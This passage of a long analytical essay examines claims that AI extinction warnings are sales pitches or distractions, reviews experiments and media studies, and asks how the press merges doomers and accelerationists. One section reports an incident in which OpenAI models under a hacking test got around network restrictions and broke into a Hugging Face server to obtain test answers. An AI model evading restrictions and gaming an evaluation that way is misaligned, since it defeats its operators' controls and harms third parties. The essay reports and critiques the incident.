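Vinsel was scolding critics, who normally have nothing to sell. Vice admitted that its own technology desk was "often fond of" such stories. But the people who sell AI also supply much of the alarm about it. In a Los Angeles Times column that Techdirt quotes, Brian Merchant wrote that OpenAI need not worry about scaring off customers, because it sells "the fearsome power that your service promises".

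In her Citation Needed essay, Molly White extends the suspicion to accelerationists, though she doesn't use Vinsel's word. She thinks predictions that AI will turn everyone into paperclips and predictions that it will cure every disease are equally convenient for people who stand to profit from AI. She also finds it odd that Silicon Valley's philosophies so often suit their followers' financial interests, and she asks where the billionaires are who adopted one of these philosophies and then decided that their wealth was indefensible.

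In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls AI companies' warnings about their own products "doom trolling". He imagines Ford warning in a slick report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and claiming it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist.

These suspicions were already years old when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years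 at more than 10 per cent. Within a week, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for slower development.

Three essays against the warnings appeared within a month. The first was Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin. According to its summary, when insiders warn of extinction, "they mean that their own work is maximally important" and needs unprecedented investment. Yet Seymour himself does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, so successfully that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, considers it a waste of time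 to guess what the executives believe.

So none of the three accuses the people giving the warnings of lying. Seymour and Ball argue that the warnings help AI companies whatever the speakers think. Proof of a speaker's sincerity therefore can't refute their argument, but it is possible to check who gained from the warnings.

### Who warns, and what they gain

If extinction warnings work as advertising, most of them should come from people who profit from AI, and the warnings should get louder when companies need money. Investors should respond by paying more, and companies should welcome warnings from their employees.

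The founding of OpenAI fits this well. Seymour, who draws on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, recalls that fear of extinction was part of the case for starting the company in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Musk, one of its early backers, liked to say that climate change was bad but would not kill everyone, whereas AI could. Seymour explains why someone who believes this would still build AI: "The risk is the justification." The argument is that if careless people are going to build AGI anyway, careful people must build it first, and they need a great deal of money to do so. An investor who accepts the warning therefore has a reason to invest. Few other warnings about a product's dangers would help a company raise money to make more of it.

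Extinction warnings may also improve a company's reputation. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that AI companies talk about existential risk to look safety-minded, and that this relieves some of the pressure on them over harm they already cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses his argument and several similar ones.

The evidence about investors is much weaker. Seymour remarks that apocalyptic claims haven't hurt the companies' valuations, and puts Anthropic's at $965 billion. That shows, at most, that a company can survive such claims. Swoboda and colleagues report that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was also growing. They find no evidence that the talk caused the funding, and suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT made some people want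 to invest and others afraid. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell in September 2026 while the warnings were spreading. Share prices fall for many reasons, so this doesn't prove that fear is bad for business, but it isn't what you'd expect if the warnings were effective advertising.

Coxon's case doesn't fit the advertising claim well. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave. Someone who wanted to talk up the company's value would have kept the shares. His case also partly answers White's question, although he is a young researcher, not one of the billionaires she had in mind. A sceptic could reply that he gained fame instead, since he was soon giving television interviews. But everyone who succeeds in warning the public becomes better known, so if fame counts as the gain, no successful warning could be evidence against the claim.

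"This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote, evidently expecting the accusation. He added that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. People trying to sell something normally make their stronger claims in public. Readers can't check one man's account of private conversations, but he was in a position to hear them.

Hubinger still works at Anthropic, and Seymour describes his statement as "officially sanctioned, even approved". Only part of that statement is useful for selling AI. A 10 per cent chance of extinction implies a very powerful product, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic has no plan yet. If talking about danger helps a company gain a reputation for care, as Thorstad thinks, then a senior safety researcher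 who says there is no plan undermines that reputation.

Many of the people who warn have no AI product to sell. Ball himself points out that Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking regularly made similar predictions. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. On the BBC's Newsnight the day after Coxon resigned, he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Concern is also fairly common among less famous researchers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions a survey of people who work on machine learning, in which the median respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

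Ball answers part of this when he writes that the industry's leaders imply AI is so dangerous precisely because it is the product of their special genius. A pioneer may well overrate the power of what he helped invent, which is a fair reason to discount Hinton's estimate somewhat. But it doesn't explain the concern of Bostrom, a philosopher who invented no AI, or of the religious leaders who signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

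Anyone who claims the warnings are advertising also has to explain why AI companies should behave so differently from other companies with dangerous products. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies have typically played the risks down. They also cite a 2024 complaint to the US financial regulator, in which whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. If warnings were simply good publicity, OpenAI would have had no reason to prevent them.

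A defender of the claim can narrow it. A chief executive's vague public warning about future machines makes the company look important and commits it to nothing, while a specific report about a fault in this year's model could cost it money. A company that cared only about profit would encourage the first and suppress the second. The OpenAI complaint is consistent with that, as is Newport's imaginary report in which Ford admits a terrible danger and then explains why it needn't do anything about it. The narrower claim is a plausible account of how some executives talk, but a poor account of Coxon, Bostrom and most of the other people who fear AI catastrophe.

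### A useful warning may still be true

A reader who learns that Sam Altman profits from fear of AI has a good reason to ignore his opinion, but the warning may still be true. It makes sense to ask people who have no AI product to sell, though they disagree with one another. Yoshua Bengio is afraid and Emily Bender thinks the fear is nonsense, so the reader still has to choose between their views.

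Seymour recognises that he needs a separate argument that the warnings are false. In the usual story about extinction, an AI picks up a goal nobody intended, such as not being switched off. It then acquires further goals that would help with the first, such as hiding its intentions and gathering resources. Seymour replies that a large language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, because it is a fixed mathematical function that runs when somebody uses it. Researchers may describe it as if it had goals, since doing so often helps them predict what it will do next. But a convenient description can't cause anything, so it can't give rise to new goals. He thinks people who warn of extinction start by talking as if a model had goals and end up talking as if those goals were real.

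Seymour applies this to an incident from July 2026. The AI company Hugging Face reported that an intruder had accessed its internal datasets, and OpenAI then admitted that the intruder was its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well they could break into computer systems, and had relaxed their usual refusals for the test. A language model by itself only continues a text, so engineers had connected the models to software that let them act as programmers, and had tuned that software for break-ins. The models inferred that a server at Hugging Face held the answers to their test, got around the restrictions on their network access, and hacked the server. Seymour concludes, with support from Newport, that "nothing went rogue". In his view, OpenAI had built a system for breaking into computers and was careless with it because it was competing with Anthropic.

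Seymour is right about the carelessness, but people who fear misaligned AI worry about exactly this kind of event, in which a system, unlike a thermostat, carries out its task by a route its operators had tried to close. Whether the models "really" had a goal is a philosophical question that made no practical difference to Hugging Face. His scepticism is better aimed at the claim that such models will want to survive, or even to get rid of people. A model that cheats on a test has shown neither wish, and the incident is weak evidence that it would develop one.

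Other writers on the left have accepted the warnings and used them against the companies. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* more or less states its whole argument in its title. It asks why private companies should have so much power over the human future, and says that AI risks many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not extinction is one of them. Seymour's own magazine took a similar line earlier in September. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) treats AI's security dangers and the disruption of jobs as major threats, and argues that managing them will require confronting the industry's concentrated power. On this view, a company that admits its product could kill everyone gives its opponents the best possible argument for controlling it. That would make the warnings an odd form of advertising, though the admission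 only matters to the company if somebody acts on it.

### Do people forget about present harms?

Lennard argues from timing that extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms. In the summer of 2026, opposition to data centres was growing across party lines, and so was support for banning AI from classrooms. She writes that the heads of the largest companies started talking about the end of the world just then. Whatever they believed, she argues, this was "a highly convenient way" to avoid discussing the harm AI already does.

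The dates allow another explanation. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September. Coxon resigned on the 8th, and Amodei published his essay in favour of a slower pace on the 12th. The other executives then endorsed it. The executives may have been responding more to Coxon's 100 million readers and to Congress than to protests about data centres. That would still be self-interested, but they would be managing a crisis that was about extinction from the start. Lennard also offers no evidence that the warnings weakened opposition to data centres, as a successful distraction would have done.

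Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited them through Prolific, a service that finds paid participants for research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

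Three groups of participants each read five headlines, with a few lines of text under each. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about AI's immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. A fourth group, the control, read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in how sensational they were.

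Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that people were confusing how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact together.

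The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. On a ten-point scale, which Hoes and Gilardi also used in June, the rise was 0.31, but the evidence for it was weaker. The table gives the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms. The last column is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

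| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
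| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted people from present harms, the effects would be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although only the first is clearly different from zero. The only negative effect is a fall of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. It just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and is the best evidence for distraction in the three experiments, but it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger.

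In the June experiment, the only one for which Hoes and Gilardi chart the ratings, people in every group also thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is a little odd, since one would expect extinction to score higher than almost anything else. People may not have thought very hard about the impact question, in which case neither the fall in May nor its absence in June deserves much weight.

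The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which an ordinary reader can hold only one worry about AI. They are weaker evidence about slower or larger effects. Participants read five headlines once, on one day, whereas Coxon's resignation led to weeks of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger nine out of ten, but a legislative committee with one afternoon for a hearing has to choose which dangers to discuss. When the University of Zurich announced the results, Hoes said only that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

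Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups and think tanks, conclude that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long. They find that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find exponential growth hard to imagine and can't see themselves in stories about the end of humanity. If they are right, extinction warnings are poor at attracting the public's attention, though they could still be good at attracting that of ministers and foundations.

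### Money, experts and official agendas

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply to Hoes and Gilardi that individuals' concern can stay the same despite large changes in who gets funding, whom governments consult and what they discuss. This is a good reply because most of the critics were talking about institutions, not about individuals' views on problems such as biased algorithms. In June 2023, for example, an editorial in Nature complained that alarm about doomsday encourages nations to race one another and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate discussion of the rules.

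Swoboda and colleagues set out the critics' argument in steps. They are not neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause and a ban. In their reconstruction, the critics claim that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and it leads politicians to steer legislation the same way. The critics conclude that it therefore distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

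They answer that ChatGPT may have attracted the investment. They agree that executives are prominent in policy discussions, but executives in other industries were prominent long before anyone worried about superintelligence, presumably because they are rich and powerful. On public debate, they reply that companies take present harms seriously when their brands are at risk. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. This example is not very convincing, because it shows that Google will fix an embarrassing product, while the critics are complaining about harms that don't embarrass anyone powerful, such as the treatment of data workers.

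People who doubt that extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms have better evidence about legislation. President Biden's executive order on AI came in October 2023, late in the year that extinction first became a mainstream topic, and it dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive", though she had warned that same month that talk of hypothetical harms diverts money and legislative attention from existing ones. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Politicians could evidently hear a lot about extinction and still act on other issues, though nobody knows what they would have done if they had heard less.

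International meetings give the critics more support. *Big bang, low bar*, a defence of taking existential risk seriously, notes that the subject had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament by 2023. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables about risks dealt with subjects connected to existential risk. The fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept this, and compare the summit to climate conferences, which focus on global warming rather than local air pollution. The comparison is reasonable, but officials also learn at a summit which experts to call afterwards, and this one gave them more chances to meet experts on existential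 risk than experts on present harms.

Two groups that work on AI's present harms received larger grants from the Ford Foundation in August 2023, after several months of headlines about extinction. The Algorithmic Justice League received $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021, a rise from about $114,000 a year to more than $440,000. DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, received $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so the August grants may reflect earlier plans, and these figures don't cover the years since.

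They also don't show that the two kinds of work receive similar sums. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was many times larger than anything Ford gave to DAIR. That money could count as diverted from AI ethics only if its donors would have been willing to spend it there. They had turned to AI because they feared a catastrophe, so it seems more likely that without that fear they would have paid for malaria nets or something else unrelated to AI.

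Google searches suggest that interest in extinction and interest in AI's present harms mostly rose together. People searched more for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" after the spring of 2023, when extinction was in the news, than in the months before. With general interest in AI held constant, more searches about extinction went with somewhat more searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and with slightly fewer for "AI ethics". These are only weak correlations. Bender and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic of the industry, also gained Twitter followers unusually fast around that time. Reporters who write about extinction presumably need somebody to say that it is nonsense. This helps the critics become known, but when Bender uses an interview to rebut Hinton, she says less about labour rights.

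Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible, and they give an example of how the two concerns could compete. Someone who worries mainly about bias might want companies to remove prejudice from training data, which someone who worries mainly about extinction might consider useless for preventing it. A regulator with a limited staff could not fully satisfy both.

There is much less evidence about who gets treated as an expert. Ball complains that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best, and reports Bender's dismay at "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Both remarks are plausible, but neither is a measurement. A researcher could compare the witnesses at hearings or the members of advisory boards before and after 2023 to see whether specialists in bias and labour lost places to specialists in extinction risk.

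Even that count would not show whether anyone had been distracted. Time spent on a danger is a distraction only if the danger deserves less time than it gets, and the two sides estimate the danger very differently. Three roundtables out of four is far too many if Bender is right about what language models can do, but it may be too few if Hubinger is right that there is more than a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying within ten years.

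## How does the press present the two camps?

Most people who know anything about effective altruists or accelerationists learned it from journalists. Several teams of researchers have studied how newspapers cover the dangers of AI, measuring how much attention extinction gets and whom reporters quote. None has measured how often journalists treat the two camps as one, so evidence of that has to come from individual articles.

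### How often extinction makes the news

The most useful count comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers 42,853 English-language articles published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, identified 16,312 articles that described harm from AI and sorted the harms by type. Of these articles, 7.2 per cent mentioned existential risk, a category that included losing control of AI as well as extinction. Half mentioned societal risks, such as lost jobs and election lies, and a third mentioned legal ones, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. So about 1,200 articles, fewer than 3 per cent of the full collection, mentioned the danger that Bengio and Andreessen disagree about.

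The true share may be somewhat higher or lower. When the researchers tested GPT-4o on 1,060 harms they had sorted themselves, it put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category. They also couldn't collect most of the articles they had found, often because of paywalls, and they counted an article that mentioned extinction in one sentence the same as one devoted to it. Even so, extinction was evidently a small part of AI news before October 2024. It became a much larger part for a while in September 2026. In the middle of that month, the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC all led with the subject, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026), written for the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters.

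Smaller studies using human readers had similar results. In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Swedish coders sorted 74 articles by subject and put 16 under ethics but only nine under risk, a category they illustrate with a warning of extinction. In *SCI-FI-PILLED MALE MYTH-MAKING*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) found 196 articles in 33 British newspapers that mentioned AI as a threat to humanity in the six months after ChatGPT's release, most of them only in passing. In the five articles she analysed closely, the threat usually appeared in a quotation from someone influential, before the writer changed the subject. Readers of such articles learn that an important person is frightened, but not how AI might kill anyone or why other people in the industry disagree.

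Headlines give a more alarming impression. Horváthová cites an earlier study of British headlines from the first five months of 2023, where "impending danger" was the most common theme, at 37 per cent. Danger includes much more than extinction, though, and the letter asking for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction both came out in those months.

Right-wing outlets wrote about existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles on AI harm, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-wing outlets. In American examples from *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), right-wing outlets reporting on unsafe AI concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets concentrated on systems that worked badly. This pattern may have changed in September 2026, when Donald Trump called the fear of extinction a hoax and a Fox News columnist, in *Networks embrace their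 latest form of panic* (2026), scolded the other networks for spreading it.

Press coverage of AI became more anxious after ChatGPT, but not much more specific. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, found that the share of articles containing language associated with danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. They also noticed more unexplained references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers". These phrases can mean a biased hiring program or the end of humanity, so readers can't tell whose worry the reporter is describing.

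Some of the negativity in AI coverage has little to do with AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared news from North America, China, India and the Middle East. About a third of North American articles on AI were negative in tone, but so were 41 per cent of those on other subjects. North American articles on AI were also 15 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral. Adjusting for differences in tone reduced the gap to five points.

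Scholars who classify arguments about AI usually keep the two camps apart. Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues list existential risk and effective accelerationism as two of four common narratives, according to the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024). In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev likewise treat people who fear extinction, accelerationists and critics of present harms as three groups, although they studied manifestos, not news. To measure lumping, a researcher would have to collect articles that mention both camps and record whether each writer attributes the same beliefs, motives or friends to them.

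### Whom reporters quote

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined the New York Times's coverage of AI from January to March 2024. Of the people reporters quoted, 67 per cent worked for commercial technology companies. Only 3.5 per cent of the people they mentioned came from civil society organisations. Times reporters tended to describe company employees as "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

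That is one newspaper over three months, but Nielsen (2024), then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, drew a similar conclusion from research on AI coverage generally. He thinks industry sources lead the coverage and that reporters often accept their claims about the technology at face value. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, researchers at Manchester and Groningen studied the New York Times, a Dutch paper and a Brazilian one, and found more criticism than they had been led to expect. Both findings could be right, since a reporter can quote an executive and still doubt what he says.

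### The fight at OpenAI

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, journalists had reason to distinguish the two camps, because a conflict between them made a good story. Two months later, Ethan Zuckerman described such a conflict in Prospect, between directors who believed AI could destroy humanity and accelerationists, with Marc Andreessen as their spokesman. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) at Harvard, where Zuckerman is a faculty associate, promoted the essay as being about a "power struggle" that would determine how AI develops.

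This version has some basis, since Helen Toner, one of the directors, had worked for the main foundation behind effective altruism. But it fits the events badly. Andreessen had no seat on the board, and Altman, whom it casts as the accelerationist, had signed the statement on extinction six months earlier. The directors said they had dismissed him because he was not "consistently candid" with them, and Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, wrote that they had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Zuckerman carefully wrote that the crisis "appeared" to be about the two schools of thought, but readers who remember only the battle have probably forgotten that qualification.

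Zuckerman describes a war between the two camps, then traces both to the movements that Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL. This helps explain where the worried directors got their ideas, but it explains less about the accelerationists. Zuckerman's evidence for including Andreessen is that Andreessen once called himself a "TESCREAList".

Zuckerman merges the camps' beliefs but not their motives, because he thinks both "sincerely believe" they are acting for the sake of countless people. He is bothered by who is left out of the debate. He points out that language models learn mostly from text from rich countries, especially America and Britain, and he wants AI developers to gather knowledge from marginalised people in the global south. Lumping the camps together does little harm to that argument, since he can ask whom both have ignored without deciding which is right. It would be much less helpful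 to a reader who wanted to know whether Altman's return had made AI safer.

### One faith

Twenty articles, essays and broadcasts, including Zuckerman's, show some of the range of press coverage. Most of the writers who merge the two camps' beliefs describe those beliefs in religious language.

Maréchal goes furthest. She begins with SpaceX, whose stock market listing in June 2026 briefly made Elon Musk a trillionaire, and says that much of its pitch to investors depends on AGI arriving soon. She says members of the "AI cult" believe they have a moral duty to build AGI "as quickly as possible", expect to merge their minds with it, and want to replace democracy with rule by a few rich men. Some of her colleagues in civil society find the acronym TESCREAL off-putting, so she offers other names for these beliefs, such as Adam Becker's "the ideology of technological salvation".

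Maréchal's description doesn't fit Eliezer Yudkowsky, whatever name the group is given. He is central to rationalism, the R in TESCREAL, but he wants a ban on building AGI. A reader who knew him only as a member of this cult would expect him to support Musk. Musk himself fits the description only partly. He predicted at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that AI would be smarter than all of humanity within five years, which matches it, but in September he also called for slower development.

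Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, recognises that the two camps disagree. He writes that rationalists are "on both sides of the AI debate", with some wanting to speed AI up and others expecting it to end the world, but he calls them one movement awaiting a "Machine God". He is less reliable on the details. He says Yudkowsky runs LessWrong, but Oliver Habryka does. He also presents effective altruism as a reason not to save the lives of the poor, though its donors have paid for many malaria nets.

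An essay published by the Social Science Research Council compares both camps to earlier prophets of the apocalypse. Apocalyptic stories usually include both ruin and paradise, so anyone who predicts either can be made to fit one. The essayist concludes that the warnings express "repressed ancient anxieties" and should matter less to policymakers. That doesn't follow, because many people have also described nuclear war, which was a real danger, in the language of the Book of Revelation.

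Farrell's essay for The Economist, *The Singularity is Nigh!*, uses religion more carefully. He starts with Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who proposed a religion of progress with Isaac Newton as its chief saint, and compares the quarrel between e/acc and the doomers to a schism. People on opposite sides of a schism have a good deal in common and may still hate each other. The comparison at least reminds readers that Andreessen does not speak for Yudkowsky, just as a Catholic bishop does not speak for Protestants.

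*P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, also distinguishes the two camps before grouping them together. Mathur calls e/acc a "powerful countercurrent" to effective altruism, but finds "an underlying layer of mutual understanding", mainly about how powerful AI will become. That is a fair summary of what the camps share. His claim that nearly all the main players are Americans to the right of centre is less convincing, since the people he discusses include a Canadian, an Estonian, a Swede and a Scot.

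### One motive

Other writers, including Seymour, Lennard, Ball and Bode, focus more on what the camps gain than on what they believe. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accuses the technology industry of persuading the press to "hyperventilate". He says that the rush to adopt AI could kill people on a large scale, but that the September coverage was about something else.

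Bonilla makes a similar accusation from the right. He suspects the "Elitist Media" of campaigning for regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Bode and Bonilla both overlook an ordinary explanation for the coverage. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had publicly agreed with Coxon's warning, and an editor could consider that news without belonging to a campaign.

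Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, combines the two kinds of merger. She attributes the warnings of both chief executives and whistleblowers to TESCREAL, and her subtitle says the warnings conceal "True Reactionary Aims". She asks why companies that expect human extinction don't shut down their AI systems. That is a good question for Altman or Dario Amodei, but it makes little sense for Jacob Coxon, who resigned.

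*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), an essay in The New Republic, says in the summary under its headline that the Silicon Valley elite "went all in" on the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. The photograph below the summary fits this claim poorly, since it shows Yudkowsky protesting outside OpenAI's headquarters. Gyauch-Lewis has a point about some donors, such as Sam Bankman-Fried, who could tell himself that getting rich was a moral duty. But Andreessen clearly belongs to the same elite, and he put "existential risk" on his list of enemies. A billionaire who wanted to justify keeping his money could also do so more easily with Andreessen's manifesto, because it doesn't ask him to give any away.

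### Two camps, or a different two

Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, calls effective altruism a "techbro creed" in The Nation and dislikes it at least as much as Gyauch-Lewis does. He is harsh about both camps but keeps them distinct. He contrasts effective altruism with Trump's "AI accelerationism", which he attributes to the president's wish to protect the stock market after Amodei's remarks about slowing down sent chip shares falling. He also mocks writers at Breitbart for imagining that "far-left" billionaires are using effective altruism to take over the world.

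Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, objects to the labels. He says that few of the people who raise safety concerns think humanity is doomed, and that nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complains that journalists rarely mention that Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried paid for much of the work on existential risk. Reporters should say who funds a think tank they quote. But the article also attributes the whole alarm to two movements. This is a version of the claim that the concern comes from a single movement, and it doesn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton is concerned.

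Plain news reports distinguished the two camps more clearly. Bloomberg's story on the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence named Prince Harry and Hinton in its headline and mentioned Steve Bannon, so its readers were unlikely to think the signatories were a Silicon Valley clique. Scribner's report on Trump and effective altruism described a conflict between the administration and people who wanted AI slowed down.

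Some explanatory journalism instead divides people by how powerful they think AI is. Vox's *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* contrasts people who expect doom with people who regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity. In *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, on WNYC's radio programme On the Media, Brooke Gladstone and Joshua Rothman discussed one narrative that exaggerates AI's power and another that plays it down. This is a sensible way to explain what Bengio and Emily Bender disagree about, but it would put Andreessen and Bengio on the same side, because both think AI is powerful. A listener could finish the programme without knowing that anyone wants to speed up AI development.

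The table sorts the twenty pieces by how their headlines and opening arguments treat the camps. Some writers appear more than once.

| Treatment of the two camps | Pieces |
|---|---|
| The same beliefs | Prospect, Farrell, Social Science Research Council, Maréchal, Johnson, Mathur, Wallens |
| The same motives | Seymour, Lennard, Ball, Bode, Bonilla, Gyauch-Lewis, Wallens |
| The same circle of people | Maréchal, Johnson, Mathur |
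| Separate camps | Futrelle, Yglesias, Freethink, Bloomberg, Scribner |
| A different division, between belief and disbelief in AI's power | Vox, WNYC |

Thirteen of the twenty pieces merge the camps in some way, but that proportion is not evidence about the wider press. The sample is hand-picked, entirely in English and mostly opinion writing, and more than half of it comes from the few weeks after Coxon's resignation. People who write essays about Silicon Valley's ideology are also more likely than other journalists to think its people share one. The table is better evidence that writers merge the camps for different reasons. Evidence that Yudkowsky is sincere, for example, would answer Bonilla's argument but not Zuckerman's.

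### Why the camps run together

Reporters who get most of their quotations from AI companies will hear both hope and fear about AI from the same people. One article Horváthová analysed, from the Independent, was headlined "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn". Its experts included Altman and Demis Hassabis as well as Hinton. A reader who saw Altman's warning there and then saw him launch a new product could easily decide that the warning and the launch belonged together, even if no journalist had said so.

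Tallinn is hard to place in either camp because he fears where the AI industry is heading and also invests in it. In September 2026 he said at the UN General Assembly that he was "completely terrified" by the industry's direction, and Mathur points out that Tallinn's stake in Anthropic could be worth billions when the company sells shares to the public. Tallinn says he invests because he is afraid, not to make money. An honest profile of him has to mention both. To show readers that the two camps differ, a reporter would do better to quote someone firmly in each, such as Andreessen and one of the religious leaders who want a ban.

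Many political journalists also had to learn the subject in a hurry. Josh Marshall, who founded Talking Points Memo and has written about American politics for decades, admitted there in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* that he found it "quite challenging to make sense of this roiling debate". A journalist in that position needs to find out quickly who these people are, and a history of the movements they came from is probably easier to find, and more entertaining, than an account of what each of them now wants governments to do. Linehan (2026), in the Irish Times media column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complains that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

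Journalists who like stories about conflict are less likely to lump the two camps together. Barakat found that the New York Times often set up heroes and villains, with Anthropic against OpenAI or the United States against China. A reporter who likes that kind of story will prefer to show the two camps as opponents and may exaggerate the conflict, as happened with OpenAI's board. Columnists trying to explain the whole industry find it more useful to treat the camps as sharing a single creed.

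## Does the public see one camp or two, and whom does it trust?

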